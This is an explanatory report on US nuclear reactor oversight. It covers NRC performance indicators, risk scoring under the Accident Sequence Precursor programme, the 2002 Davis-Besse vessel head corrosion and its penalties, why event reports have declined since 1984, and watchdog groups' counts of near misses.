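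The original oversight process also included an indicator that counted reactor trips in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The NRC replaced it after people raised concerns that it could have unintended effects on operators' decisions (Riti 2026, *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*). An incentive that affects how operators respond to a trip is more dangerous than one that affects paperwork. The replacement proved hard to apply, and it accounted for four of the eight questions about indicators that licensees formally submitted from 2022. Riti wrote the paper for NEI to argue that the NRC should abolish the replacement, so the paper presents the indicator's problems more fully than its benefits.

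NRC staff believe that scoring affects how hard licensees look for problems. Gavrilas recommended that white inspection findings no longer count in the Action Matrix if the licensee identified the problem itself. Staff estimated that the change would have applied to about 20 per cent of white findings from 2015 to 2024, although old inspection reports did not always make clear who had found the problem. They expected it to encourage licensees to find and fix faults before the equipment was needed in an accident. They also acknowledged the objections that licensees already have a duty to find such problems, that the change could hide a plant's decline, and that licensees might argue with inspectors over who deserved the credit. The commissioners approved the change in January 2026.

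This credit applies to inspection findings, not to performance indicators. Suppose a licensee's engineers review old calculations and discover that the auxiliary feedwater pumps would have failed at low voltage. If an inspector writes a white finding about the error, the licensee may receive credit for discovering it. But the LER still adds one to the functional failure count, as it would if the pumps had failed when needed.

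## Scoring event reports by risk of core damage, and the Davis-Besse corrosion of 2002

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program estimates the chance that an event or condition would have led to reactor core damage. It is separate from the functional failure indicator, which does not measure how dangerous each fault was.

The idea of scoring events by risk predates the Three Mile Island accident. In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study used probabilities to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, and in 1978 a committee that reviewed the study recommended analysing real events in the same way. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to this recommendation and to the Rogovin inquiry. The programme began in the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data. When the commissioners moved it to the agency's research office in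 1998, they insisted that this work stay independent of licensing.

### How analysts screen and model the reports

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, read the LERs first. They select reactor trips with complications, events that could start an accident (such as a coolant leak or a loss of power from the grid), and faults that disabled at least one train of an important safety system. They can also select any other event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85 per cent of LERs.

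An NRC analyst then tries to rule out each remaining event quickly. The analyst can assume the worst, for instance that a pump did not work at all for the longest time the evidence allows. If the risk is still tiny, a finer calculation is unnecessary. The analyst can also rule out events in which equipment was degraded but would have worked, or in which a fault lasted less time than the technical specifications allow for repairs.

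For the remaining events, the analyst uses a computer model of the particular plant, built from event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something like a broken pipe and branches wherever a safety function could work or fail, until each path ends with a safe core or a damaged one. A fault tree lists the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would make one of those functions fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in damage gives the total probability of core damage.

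If the pump in train A had failed, the analyst would set its chance of failure to 1, run the model again, and then consider whether the operators could have repaired the pump or used something else. A licensee that wants credit for another pump has to show that its operators had a procedure for it, had trained on it, and would have had enough time to use it. The NRC gives no credit for anything the licensee added after the event.

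### Two measures of risk

The NRC uses one measure for events and another for lasting faults. For an event that disrupted the plant, such as a reactor trip or a loss of grid power, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given the event and any equipment that was not working at the time.

If a fault existed for a while but nothing upset the plant, the analyst calculates how much the fault added to the chance of core damage while it lasted:

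increase in core damage probability ≈ (core damage frequency with the fault − normal core damage frequency) × duration

The numbers in this example are invented. A plant normally has a core damage frequency of 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years of operation. A dead pump raises this to 0.0002 a year, and mechanics repair it after 90 days. Over those 90 days, the failure increases the probability of core damage by (0.0002 − 0.00001) × 90/365, which is about 0.000047, or 47 in a million. If they had repaired the pump after one day, the increase would have been about 0.5 in a million.

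When a reactor trips while a fault is present, the analyst calculates both measures and keeps the higher one. The table shows how the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page classifies the results, with the matching colours for inspection findings.

| Chance of core damage | Classification | Colour of an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |
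| 1 to 10 in a million | Precursor | White |
| 10 to 100 in a million | Precursor | Yellow |
| 100 to 1,000 in a million | Important precursor | Red |
| 1,000 in a million (1 in 1,000) or more | Significant precursor | Red |

For events such as trips, the lowest threshold can be higher than one in a million. An event must score at least as high as the risk the NRC calculates for that plant losing both its normal feedwater and its condenser with no way to restore them. This keeps out routine trips, but it can also exclude an event that scores higher than a fault that counts. In March 2024 a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, the reactor tripped, and one safety train had to rely on its diesel generator. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the risk at 6 in a million, but the event did not count because Waterford's threshold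 was 18 in a million. The same report counts a relief valve fault at the South Texas plant with a preliminary score of 3 in a million, because that was a lasting fault.

When faults overlap, the analyst scores the period of overlap separately from the rest of the time and adds the results. Suppose a diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have run at any time since the previous test. During that month, mechanics had the plant's other generator out of service for five days. A loss of grid power would have been much more dangerous during those five days, because neither generator would have been available.

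Analysts look for such overlaps in the plant's other LERs from up to a year before the event. But a licensee often doesn't have to file an LER when one train of several fails, so some overlaps never appear in the files. The NRC acknowledges this gap and tries to narrow it with inspection reports and information from its regional staff. The reporting exceptions for minor faults therefore make it harder to see when two minor faults combined into a serious one.

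The NRC also scores inspection findings by risk, but each finding covers a single mistake by the licensee, while the precursor programme considers everything that was wrong at the time, whether or not anyone was to blame. After a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC first attributed the failure to a mistake by the licensee, then decided it could not. Without a finding, the NRC gave no final risk score. The programme's analysts calculated the added risk themselves, as 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other.

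### Results since 1969

The NRC has scored events as far back as 1969. Its list of significant precursors contains 41 events from 1969 to 1979, 12 from the 1980s, 3 from the 1990s, and 1 since then, the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The list omits the Three Mile Island accident because that accident damaged the core.

The highest score, 0.4, is for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The next highest, 0.3, is for a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California. An instrument power supply failed and the plant lost its main feedwater. The operators were slow to start the backup because a false reading showed enough water in the steam generators.

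Davis-Besse accounts for 7 of the 57 events, more than any other plant. Its stuck relief valve of September 1977 scored 0.001, the lowest score on the list, even though the event resembled the Three Mile Island accident. A test that December, in which neither of the plant's emergency feedwater pumps worked properly, scored 0.03.

The long-term fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Until 1992 the NRC used simpler calculations, which may have exaggerated some early risks. But early screeners usually discarded failures that left a redundant train working, so the precursor count for the 1970s and 1980s is probably too low. The NRC cautions against judging whether the industry has become safer from precursor data alone.

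From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors, its lowest total for any ten-year period, with no clear trend within the decade. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the risk from all 74, so the number of precursors in a year is a poor guide to that year's risk.

In 2024 the NRC started with 165 LERs, analysed 24 events, and found 9 precursors. An inspection at Waterford led to a tenth, for which the licensee had issued no LER. Eight of the ten were lasting faults, each present for between 92 days and a year. Faults in a diesel generator or its ventilation caused six of the ten. Two of those six came from a single generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, because the fault was counted once for each of the two reactors there.

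Emergency diesel generators fail most often in precursors, along with high-pressure coolant injection at boiling-water reactors. Diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, matching the programme's record from 1990 to 1992. The problem continued into 2025, when water got into the lubricating oil of a generator at Hope Creek in New Jersey, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*. Inadequate procedures and failure to correct known problems were the usual causes of inspection findings that had a large effect on the risk.

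The programme is still running, and the NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* on 16 June 2026. The NRC kept its research office separate when it reorganised that April, although it intends to make sure its research programme is "right-sized". The NRC must report significant precursors to Congress as abnormal occurrences. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), no event at a power plant met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence in the 2025 fiscal year.

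### The cavity in the vessel head

The head of a reactor vessel is its domed lid. At Davis-Besse it was carbon steel 6.63 inches thick, with a thin stainless steel liner on the inside. Nickel alloy nozzles pass through the head and hold the mechanisms that move the control rods. The coolant in a pressurized-water reactor contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. The stainless steel liner resists this acid, which corrodes carbon steel.

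Cracks formed in some of the nozzles, and coolant seeped through a crack in nozzle 3 onto the surrounding steel. The licensee, FirstEnergy, later concluded that this crack had probably leaked for six to eight years. Boric acid from the coolant slowly dissolved the reactor vessel head from the outside.

The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) describes how workers discovered the damage. The plant shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002, and inspections found cracks through the walls of three nozzles. On 6 March workers stopped repairing nozzle 3 because the repair machine was behaving strangely. As they removed the machine, the nozzle, which sound steel would have held in place, tipped over against its neighbour. The workers cleared away large deposits of boric acid and on 8 March saw a cavity in the reactor vessel head.

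The cavity had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches and went all the way through the carbon steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC task force's report. Only the liner held back the coolant over about 16.5 square inches at the bottom of the cavity. The NRC gives the liner's thickness as 3/8 of an inch, while NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, gives 3/16. In normal operation the coolant is at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, so it would have pushed on the exposed liner with over 33,000 pounds of force.

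Designers had added the liner to resist corrosion, not to hold that pressure. If it had burst, coolant would have escaped through the top of the vessel and the plant would have needed its emergency cooling. The liner held, and no radioactive release followed.

### Early signs and a postponed inspection

In 1988 the NRC told licensees of pressurized-water reactors to set up programmes against boric acid corrosion. In 1993 the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that a leaking nozzle was unlikely to cause extensive damage to a vessel head because workers would notice the leak first.

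Davis-Besse had several warning signs of corrosion. Boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors and built up on the containment's air coolers. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had to clean the coolers nine times in 1999, after several years in which they had not needed cleaning. The deposits were reddish-brown, but FirstEnergy thought the rust came from the coolers themselves. During the refuelling outage in 2000, staff found rust and large amounts of boric acid on the vessel head, and the NRC's resident inspector saw an image of it. FirstEnergy later said that its staff had recognised each problem but not their "collective significance".

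In 2001 inspectors at another plant found cracks running around the circumference of nozzles. These are more dangerous than cracks running along a nozzle, because pressure could eject the nozzle from the head. The NRC issued a bulletin about inspecting nozzles for these cracks. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its refuelling outage in early 2002, citing workers' exposure to radiation, and argued that waiting added little risk. The NRC agreed to the delay. NIRS said internal NRC records and e-mails showed that the agency had overruled the safety concerns of its own staff and senior managers.

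The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) gives a best estimate of 6 in a million for the risk from nozzle ejection over about six weeks, a period comparable to the delay. The decision could therefore look reasonable to someone who knew only about the possible cracks. Over a full year, the estimated risk was 50 in a million from nozzle ejection alone and about 6,000 in a million from everything that was actually wrong with the plant.

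### How the NRC scored the condition

The score of 6,000 in a million, or 0.006, covers two other faults that FirstEnergy found while the reactor was shut down. In September 2002 it determined that loose paint and other debris could block the screen over the emergency sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment. After a large leak, pumps draw spilled water from the sump and send it back to the core. In October FirstEnergy found that debris in this water could wreck the high pressure injection pumps. The unsuitable paint and the flaw in the pumps both dated from the plant's construction.

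Analysts scored the three faults together over the year to February 2002. Nobody knew how fast the cavity had grown, so experts estimated how large it might have been a year earlier, and the analysts simulated many possible histories of its growth. They estimated the probability of a large break that year at 0.03, compared with a usual yearly figure of 0.000005. The probability was 0.015 for a medium break and 0.17 for a small one. All three estimates include the chance of a nozzle being ejected. Together, they give the head roughly a one-in-five chance of failing in some way within the year.

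Even after a break, the emergency systems might have prevented core damage. Most of the score comes from a large break followed by a blocked sump. The analysts put the chance of a blockage after a large break at 0.2, and the chance that cooling would then fail permanently at 0.8. Multiplying these by the 0.03 chance of a large break gives about 0.005 of the total score of 0.006.

These inputs were uncertain, especially the one for the sump. Other plausible assumptions gave totals from about 0.002 to 0.03, but even the lowest was twice the threshold for a significant precursor.

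Together, the three faults scored about ten times the sum of their separate scores, because the weak head made it far more likely that the plant would need the sump and pumps. Scored alone, the damaged head came to about 600 in a million, which is below the threshold for "significant". The sump came to about 1 in a million and the pumps to about 3. Some of the increase in the combined score came from a change in the model. Older models gave any plant's sump a 50 in a million chance of failing, which newer research on debris had shown was probably much too low.

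### Investigations and penalties

Between 6 and 10 March, FirstEnergy told the NRC about the cavity, according to a letter from the NRC (2002), and the agency soon barred the plant from restarting without NRC approval. FirstEnergy first expected the repairs to add 60 to 90 days to the outage, Nuclear Engineering International reported, but the NRC did not allow a restart until February 2004. By then the plant had a replacement head, and the company had to pay for yearly outside assessments for the next five years.

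The company's own investigation, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002), attributed the failure to detect the leak early to inadequate inspection of the head. An NRC task force concluded that the damage had been preventable and that the NRC, FirstEnergy and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants. It also found that FirstEnergy had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had not put together what it already knew about the plant. This last failure closely resembles what the inquiries found after Three Mile Island.

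The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. The agency set up a clearinghouse where staff meet daily to review new event reports, and trained inspectors to recognise the effects of boric acid. It also ordered licensees with vulnerable vessel heads to check the surface for leaks and test the nozzles with methods that can detect cracks before they leak.

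The NRC fined the company $5.45 million. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay a further $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects to defer a criminal prosecution. The subsidiary admitted the government could prove that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing that the plant could safely run past 31 December 2001.

Prosecutors also charged three people with concealing information and making false statements. Two were convicted and received three years' probation and fines of $7,500 and $4,500. A jury acquitted the third. The NRC banned four people from nuclear work for five years. It later settled with two of them, and a third accepted the ban. The agency's licensing board cancelled the ban on the fourth, one of the two convicted men, because it found too little evidence that he had known the information was false.

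### Reporting depends on detection

The cavity was reportable under the criterion for seriously degraded barriers because acid had removed the full thickness of structural steel from part of the coolant boundary. FirstEnergy's LER is dated 29 April 2002, 52 days after workers saw the cavity. But reporting deadlines start at discovery, and nobody discovered the leak for years. A shorter deadline or a lower threshold for damaged barriers would have made no difference while the damage was hidden under the deposits.

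A duty to report warning signs might have helped, but the NRC's resident inspector had already seen evidence of rust on the head, and no one had thoroughly examined the metal. A reporting rule can give a licensee a reason to avoid such an examination, because it only has to report what it finds. The false statements made this worse by helping persuade the NRC to let the plant run without the inspection most likely to reveal the problem.

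The precursor programme has the same limitation. It recorded no significant precursors at any US plant between 1996 and the discovery at Davis-Besse, although acid was eating into the vessel head for much of that time. The programme could score the condition only after workers found it. The faults in the sump and pumps had existed for even longer, and FirstEnergy found them only when the shutdown brought closer scrutiny of the plant.

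A discovery at the same plant in 2010 shows the value of requiring inspections. During a refuelling outage that began on 28 February, FirstEnergy examined every nozzle in the replacement head, as the NRC now required. Ultrasonic and other tests found signs of flaws in 24 of them. The cracks had developed unusually early, largely because the head had run slightly hotter than expected. This time there was only a little boric acid on the head, and the steel was still sound. The NRC judged that without the inspection, the cracking could have led to a situation like the one in 2002.

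The NRC's commissioners have approved changes that cut resources for safety inspection by about 38 per cent, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Inspection findings accounted for 51 per cent of the precursors from 2015 to 2024, so the cut could lower the count. The count need not fall by as much, because licensees find many faults through their own tests. If it does fall over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether the plants have become safer or inspectors are finding less.

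## Why the number of event reports has fallen since 1984

US licensees filed about 4,500 LERs in 1982. For 2024, the NRC's precursor analysts had 165 to screen. The rate fell from about one report a week per reactor to fewer than two a year. Plants became more reliable over those four decades, but the NRC also stopped requiring many kinds of report, and licensees and inspectors searched much harder for faults in some years than in others.

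### LERs per reactor, 1982 to 2024

The figures in this table come from different kinds of count, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| Year | LERs | Operating reactors | LERs per reactor | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | About 4,500 | About 80 | About 56 | Reports that NRC staff screened by hand |
| 1997 | 1,975 | 110 | 18.0 | Count in an NRC study |
| 2000, before the new rule | About 1,400 | 104 | 13.5 | NRC estimate |
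| 2001, under the new rule | About 1,130 | 104 | 10.9 | NRC estimate |
| 2024 | 165 | 94 | 1.8 | Reports that entered precursor screening |

The 1997 count is from the NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, for which Lloyd and colleagues reviewed all of that year's LERs, counting each report once for every reactor it affected. The 2024 figure probably counts a shared report only once, which would make the fall look larger than it was. But even if every 2024 report had covered two reactors, the rate would be 3.5 reports per reactor, about a fifth of the 1997 rate. The two estimates come from a notice about the paperwork burden of the 2000 rule, *Agency information collection activities*. It puts the annual number of written reports at 1,130 after a reduction of 270, which implies about 1,400 before.

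The definition of a reportable event changed in January 1984 and again in January 2001. A smaller revision came in between. Jordan (1992) circulated it in *Implementation of Regulatory Reform*, after President Bush wrote to the heads of government agencies in April 1992. The office that had analysed the reports since 1979 closed in March 1999. Later that year the NRC published a list of the raw sources behind each chapter of the office's annual report.

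Before the 1984 change, predictions of how it would affect the workload differed. Of the 47 letters that Heltemes summarised, five predicted a large increase, in one case to three times the existing effort, and two predicted significantly fewer LERs. The two were right about the number of reports, as the rate per reactor fell by about two-thirds between 1982 and 1997, even though the new rule added an LER for almost every reactor trip. The number of reactors rose by about 30 over the same years, so a shrinking fleet cannot explain any of this first fall.

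### Telephone notifications since 2000

Figures on telephone notifications are more detailed but cover a shorter period. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* uses notifications from 2000 to 2022 in an internal database to calculate average rates for each criterion, excluding declared emergencies.

| Reason for the call | Calls per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Major loss of emergency assessment, off-site response or communications | 0.78 |
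| A safety function could have failed (four functions combined) | 0.74 |
| News release or notice to another agency | 0.53 |
| Certain safety systems start | 0.48 |
| Reactor trip | 0.47 |
| Unanalyzed condition | 0.26 |
| Shutdown required by the technical specifications | 0.17 |
| Seriously degraded plant or barrier | 0.14 |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor coolant system, or should have | 0.05 |
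| Contaminated person goes to an outside medical facility | 0.03 |
| Emergency departure from the technical specifications | Less than 0.01 |

At these rates, a licensee would report a seriously degraded plant or barrier about once every seven years for each reactor. The rates add up to about 3.6 calls per reactor each year, but the true average is lower because one call can cite several criteria. The NRC gives a total of 2.3 for 2017 to 2022.

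New guidance may explain part of the difference. In September 2014 the NRC issued a supplement on the largest category, the loss of emergency assessment, response or communications. If licensees had stopped making these calls altogether, the total would have fallen by about 0.8, more than half the gap between 3.6 and 2.3. The analysis does not give yearly figures for each criterion, so it does not show how far these calls actually fell.

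These rates include notifications that licensees later retracted. The NRC says retractions have become less common in all the categories it wants to drop, and it expects licensees to keep improving.

In the 2000 paperwork notice, the NRC estimated that licensees would make 1,220 calls a year under the new rule, or 11.7 per reactor, more than three times the average that followed. That estimate was probably too high, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same calls and the early years may have been busier than the later ones. If the NRC's estimate of 1,130 LERs was too high by the same factor, licensees filed only about 350 a year after the change. The number of LERs per reactor would then have fallen by about half between 2001 and 2024, rather than by more than 80 per cent.

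### How much the 2001 rule changed the count

A rule change should cause a sudden drop in reports when it takes effect, even if the plants themselves don't change. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2000) estimated from past reports that licensees would file 270 fewer LERs and make 180 fewer calls a year. Many of the LERs no longer filed would have described insignificant design problems, or late tests that showed the equipment was working.

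The effect on the rate is simple to calculate:

1. Before the change, 1,400 LERs from 104 reactors come to 13.5 per reactor.
2. After it, 1,130 LERs from the same reactors come to 10.9 per reactor.
3. The rate therefore falls by 19 per cent, although every pump and valve is in the same condition as before.

The same calculation for telephone calls gives a fall of 13 per cent. The NRC expected the industry to save 13,770 hours of work a year, counting 50 hours for each LER and an hour and a half for each call.

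The fleet has also shrunk, from 104 reactors to 94. At 10.9 LERs each, 94 reactors would file about 1,020 a year. The new rule and the closures together would therefore explain a fall of about 380 from the NRC's estimate of 1,400. The actual number fell to 165, a drop more than three times as large.

In 2001 the NRC changed which safety-system starts licensees had to report, so counts from before and after that year use different definitions. Licensees had previously reported the start of any "engineered safety feature", as defined in each plant's own safety documents. Several plants did not include their emergency diesel generators, and several pressurized-water reactors left out auxiliary feedwater, while most plants included less important systems such as ventilation for the fuel building. The NRC replaced these varying definitions with a fixed list of systems. Some licensees had to report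 more as a result, although the NRC expected fewer reports overall.

### Reactor trips, safety systems and precursors

If plants became more reliable, events that are hard to overlook should also have become rarer. Reactor trips are the best example of such events, because the plant stops producing electricity. The NRC counted more than 500 trips in 1985 and about 50 in the 2007 fiscal year. Over the same period, the average number of events it classed as significant fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1. In 2007 licensees recorded only about 25 starts of safety systems across the fleet.

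Since 1984 nearly every one of these trips has required an LER, so the fall in trips removed about 450 reports a year. Narrower reporting rules can't have caused this part of the decline, which almost certainly reflects a real drop in events.

Trip counts depend partly on event reports. Since 2011, the NRC has compiled its figures from the telephone notifications and LERs. The NRC says its older trend indicators, which included trips and significant events, also used the plants' monthly operating reports. But a licensee that failed to report a trip would still have to explain to the resident inspector why the plant had stopped generating power. Other measures are easier to distort. For example, Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) tracks events from 1988 to 2022 that could have started an accident, but it takes them from LERs, so it would miss any that licensees did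 not report.

Precursors also became less common in the 1990s. The NRC found five in 1997, about half as many as in each of the two years before. That was the first year since 1970 in which no precursor had a chance of core damage above 1 in 10,000. Auxiliary feedwater faults contributed to between one and ten precursors every year from 1984 to 1996, but to none in 1997. The NRC (1998) found that their decline over the whole period was statistically significant.

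After that, the measures diverge. The NRC reports that the average number of significant events has stayed near zero for more than 25 years, so it had little room to improve. The trip rate in the 2007 fiscal year was about 0.5 per reactor, close to the average of 0.47 trip notifications for 2000 to 2022. The precursor programme found an average of 7.4 precursors a year from 2015 to 2024, more than in 1997, although its methods have changed since then. But the number of LERs fell by about 90 per cent between 1997 and 2024.

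In 1997 about one LER in 400 led to a precursor, compared with about one in 18 in 2024. Better detection of precursors may explain some of the increase, but the difference is so large that most of the reports no longer being filed were probably about minor events. If licensees had been withholding reports of serious and minor events equally, the number of precursors should have fallen along with the number of LERs.

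An outside count gives a little more evidence of improvement in the early 2010s. *5th Annual UCS Report on the NRC and Nuclear Power Safety* (Wright, 2015) summarised the events that led to special NRC inspections because they had increased the chance of core damage at least tenfold. There were 15 in 2011, 14 in 2012, 10 in 2013 and 9 in 2014. These numbers are small, cover only four years and depend on which events the NRC chose to inspect.

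### Why reports of design faults tripled in two years

The count can also rise sharply without the plants getting worse. Lloyd and colleagues tracked a group of LERs that covered design-basis problems, degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions. Licensees filed between 155 and 184 a year from 1985 to 1987, then about 250 in both 1988 and 1989. The increase came after the NRC introduced widespread inspections in 1987 to check whether safety systems could actually do their jobs.

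A much larger rise came after 1995, when design problems emerged at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and elsewhere. The NRC sent teams to examine plant designs, surveyed licensees and issued notices. Licensees also began to check their own records more thoroughly. Design-basis LERs rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997, when they made up 29 per cent of all LERs.

In 70 per cent of the 1997 reports, the causes included a design error that dated back to the plant's original licensing. Reactors licensed before 1975 averaged 6.1 reports, compared with 3.6 for those licensed after 1984. The average across all reactors was 5.1, but six reactors filed 28 per cent of the total, and Crystal River 3 in Florida filed the most, with 37. The study also found that from 1995 to 1997 the number of reports appeared to rise with the hours that NRC inspectors spent on engineering.

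Many of the reports were about minor problems. The NRC's *1997 Licensee Event Reports With Design-Basis Issues*, a draft list of that year's cases, includes ten from the Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut, which had no fuel in its reactor. In one, the licensee reported that the river supplying its cooling water had sometimes been colder than the 35°F minimum in the plant's design calculations. The colder water did no harm, and the NRC put the report in its lowest category, "no impact on the plant". Another was about a valve that had failed a leak test, perhaps because of how staff did the test. The licensee was not sure the valve had ever been inoperable, but reported the failure to be cautious.

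The year 1997 had the most design-basis reports of any year in the study but very few precursors. Licensees were finding and fixing errors that had been there for decades, and a regulator that judged safety by the number of reports would have wrongly concluded that the plants were deteriorating. When inspectors move on to other subjects and the count falls, it is just as easy to conclude wrongly that the plants have become safer.

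More inspections could also damage a licensee's reputation. Lloyd and colleagues found that the NRC's ratings of licensees' engineering often declined as the NRC did more engineering inspections.

### Evidence of unreported conditions

Under-reporting is the hardest explanation to test, because an event that a licensee wrongly leaves out is missing from every count based on reports. It should affect some reporting criteria more than others, because a licensee can easily persuade itself that a worn pump would have worked, but not that a reactor trip never happened. If under-reporting had grown, reports of safety functions that could have failed should have fallen faster than reports of trips. The NRC's published averages for 2000 to 2022 can't show whether this happened, because each average covers all 23 years.

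The sticking control rods of 1985, the Waterford precursor of 2024 and the Davis-Besse corrosion show that reportable or risky conditions have gone unreported, though only the Davis-Besse case involved deliberate deception. These cases don't show how often this happens. Inspection findings account for about half of recent precursors, but that share doesn't measure under-reporting either, because the licensee may also have reported the same fault.

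Licensees' comments on the 1999 proposal show that they cared about how reports affected their scores. Most asked the NRC to stop requiring reports when high-pressure coolant injection was out of service, because other systems could do its job. They also complained that each report counted as a functional failure and made the plant's performance look worse than it was. The NRC refused, partly because it wanted the failures in its indicator. Concern about scores could also influence a licensee's private decision about whether to report a doubtful case.

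The penalty for failing to file a report is usually modest. When the NRC changed the rules in 2000, it said that failure to file an LER would be an example of a Severity Level IV violation, the lowest of its four formal levels. It reserved Level III for more serious cases, such as a missing or late telephone call that substantially affected the agency's response. This ranking makes sense if reports are meant to let the NRC act, but it gives a licensee little to fear from not reporting a fault it has already repaired.

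The NRC stopped citing licensees for failing to make five kinds of required call, so notification counts for 2026 are not comparable with those for earlier years, even before any change to the regulation.

### How much of the fall reflects better safety

Plants did improve greatly before about 2000. Trips and significant events both fell by about 90 per cent or more between 1985 and 2007, and most of the fall in significant events had happened by the late 1990s. But LERs fell after 1982 partly because, from 1984, licensees no longer had to report many minor faults, and there is no reliable way to separate the effect of this change from that of the improvement.

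For the years since 1997, a rough calculation is possible. Licensees filed about 1,810 fewer LERs in 2024 than in 1997:

- The fleet lost 16 reactors, which at the 1997 rate would have filed about 290 reports.
- The NRC expected the 2001 rule to remove about 270.
- The surge in design-basis reports between 1995 and 1997 had added about 370, which would have disappeared once the extra scrutiny ended.

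Together these come to about 930, or half of the fall. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the design-basis reports in the surge were also of the kind that the 2001 rule stopped requiring. That leaves at least half of the fall to be explained by better equipment and maintenance, changes in guidance, differences in counting, and under-reporting.

Better maintenance probably explains some of this remainder, since it can prevent small faults that would never have led to a trip or a precursor. But the measures that depend least on licensees' choices show little sign of the tenfold improvement in safety after 1997 that the number of LERs might suggest.

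## What watchdog groups found in the public reports, 2006 to the present

The number of event reports is a poor guide to safety, so anyone outside the NRC who wants to judge the plants has to read the reports themselves. The NRC's online search tool covers LERs back to January 1980, according to Lochbaum. A reader can often follow a fault from the first telephone call through the LER to an inspection report and a risk score. By 2024 licensees were filing so few LERs that one person could probably read a year's worth in a few weeks.

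Two campaigning groups, Greenpeace and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), have used the NRC's public records to count "near misses", a term that does not appear in the agency's rules. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power. Lochbaum, who ran the UCS nuclear safety project, is an engineer who had worked at nuclear plants and did not consider himself an opponent of nuclear power.

### Greenpeace's list of precursors

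Greenpeace's *An American Chernobyl* (2006) listed nearly 200 near misses at US reactors in the 20 years after Chernobyl. Greenpeace used this term for events that the NRC had scored as precursors, and did not calculate any risks itself. Eight of the events had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, and another 49 had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Greenpeace counted each affected reactor separately, so a single loss of grid power at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 1990 accounts for two of the eight entries in the top group. The 49 lower entries cover 41 events when grouped by plant and date. That count may be one too high, because two losses of grid power at the Summer plant, dated 11 January and 11 July 1989, have the same score and could be one event with a mistyped date.

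The top eight scores add up to about 0.023 and the other 49 to about 0.013, which together imply roughly a 4 per cent chance of one core-damage accident in 20 years. This risk is serious but much smaller than the report's title suggests, and core damage need not cause a release on the scale of Chernobyl. Greenpeace argued, however, that US containments would probably fail after a meltdown.

The scores may be too low. Greenpeace used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, to obtain a 2002 NRC memo on precursors from 1993 to 2000. Five of the 54 events that scored above 1 in 100,000 were of a kind that plant risk models usually left out, and those five accounted for about 42 per cent of the total risk. The memo's author warned that a regulator relying on such models could miss much of the danger.

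Greenpeace also pointed out that only one of the eight reactors in the top group had been on the NRC's list of problem plants beforehand. This is weak evidence of poor oversight. About half of the 49 lower entries involved a loss of grid power, which a storm can cause even at a well-run plant.

In 2016 Greenpeace published an update listing 166 near misses from the previous decade. The NRC rated ten of them as important precursors, according to EcoWatch's *10 Near Misses at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). The yearly average rose from about 10 to about 17, but this does not show that plants became more dangerous, because the NRC's scoring methods had changed and Greenpeace had warned that its first list was incomplete.

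### Lochbaum's reviews of special inspections

Lochbaum could not use precursor scores for an annual review because the NRC often took years to finish them. He instead included every event for which the NRC had sent a special team to a plant, and no others (Lochbaum 2015, *Nuclear Near-Misses*). This kept him from picking the most alarming cases, but it made his count depend on the NRC's decisions about where to send these teams.

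In the UCS reviews, Lochbaum wrote that the NRC sends a special inspection team when the chance of core damage rises tenfold, an augmented team when it rises a hundredfold, and an incident team when it rises a thousandfold. This simplifies the NRC procedure he cited, which sorts events by their calculated probability of core damage, in bands that start at one in a million. An event can therefore qualify for a team and still be very unlikely to damage the core.

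The first review appeared in March 2011, during the Fukushima accident in Japan. Lochbaum (2011), in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010*, described 14 events. The NRC had sent special inspection teams to 13 of them and an augmented inspection team to the other. He concluded that the owners could have avoided nearly all of the events by fixing known faults in time. This finding is more useful than the number of events because he based it on what happened at each plant.

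Lochbaum also looked for good work by the NRC. At Oconee in South Carolina, a safety system on one reactor failed a test, and the owner insisted that the other two reactors could not have the same fault. NRC inspectors kept pressing until the owner tested the systems on those reactors, and both failed.

### Four cases from the reviews

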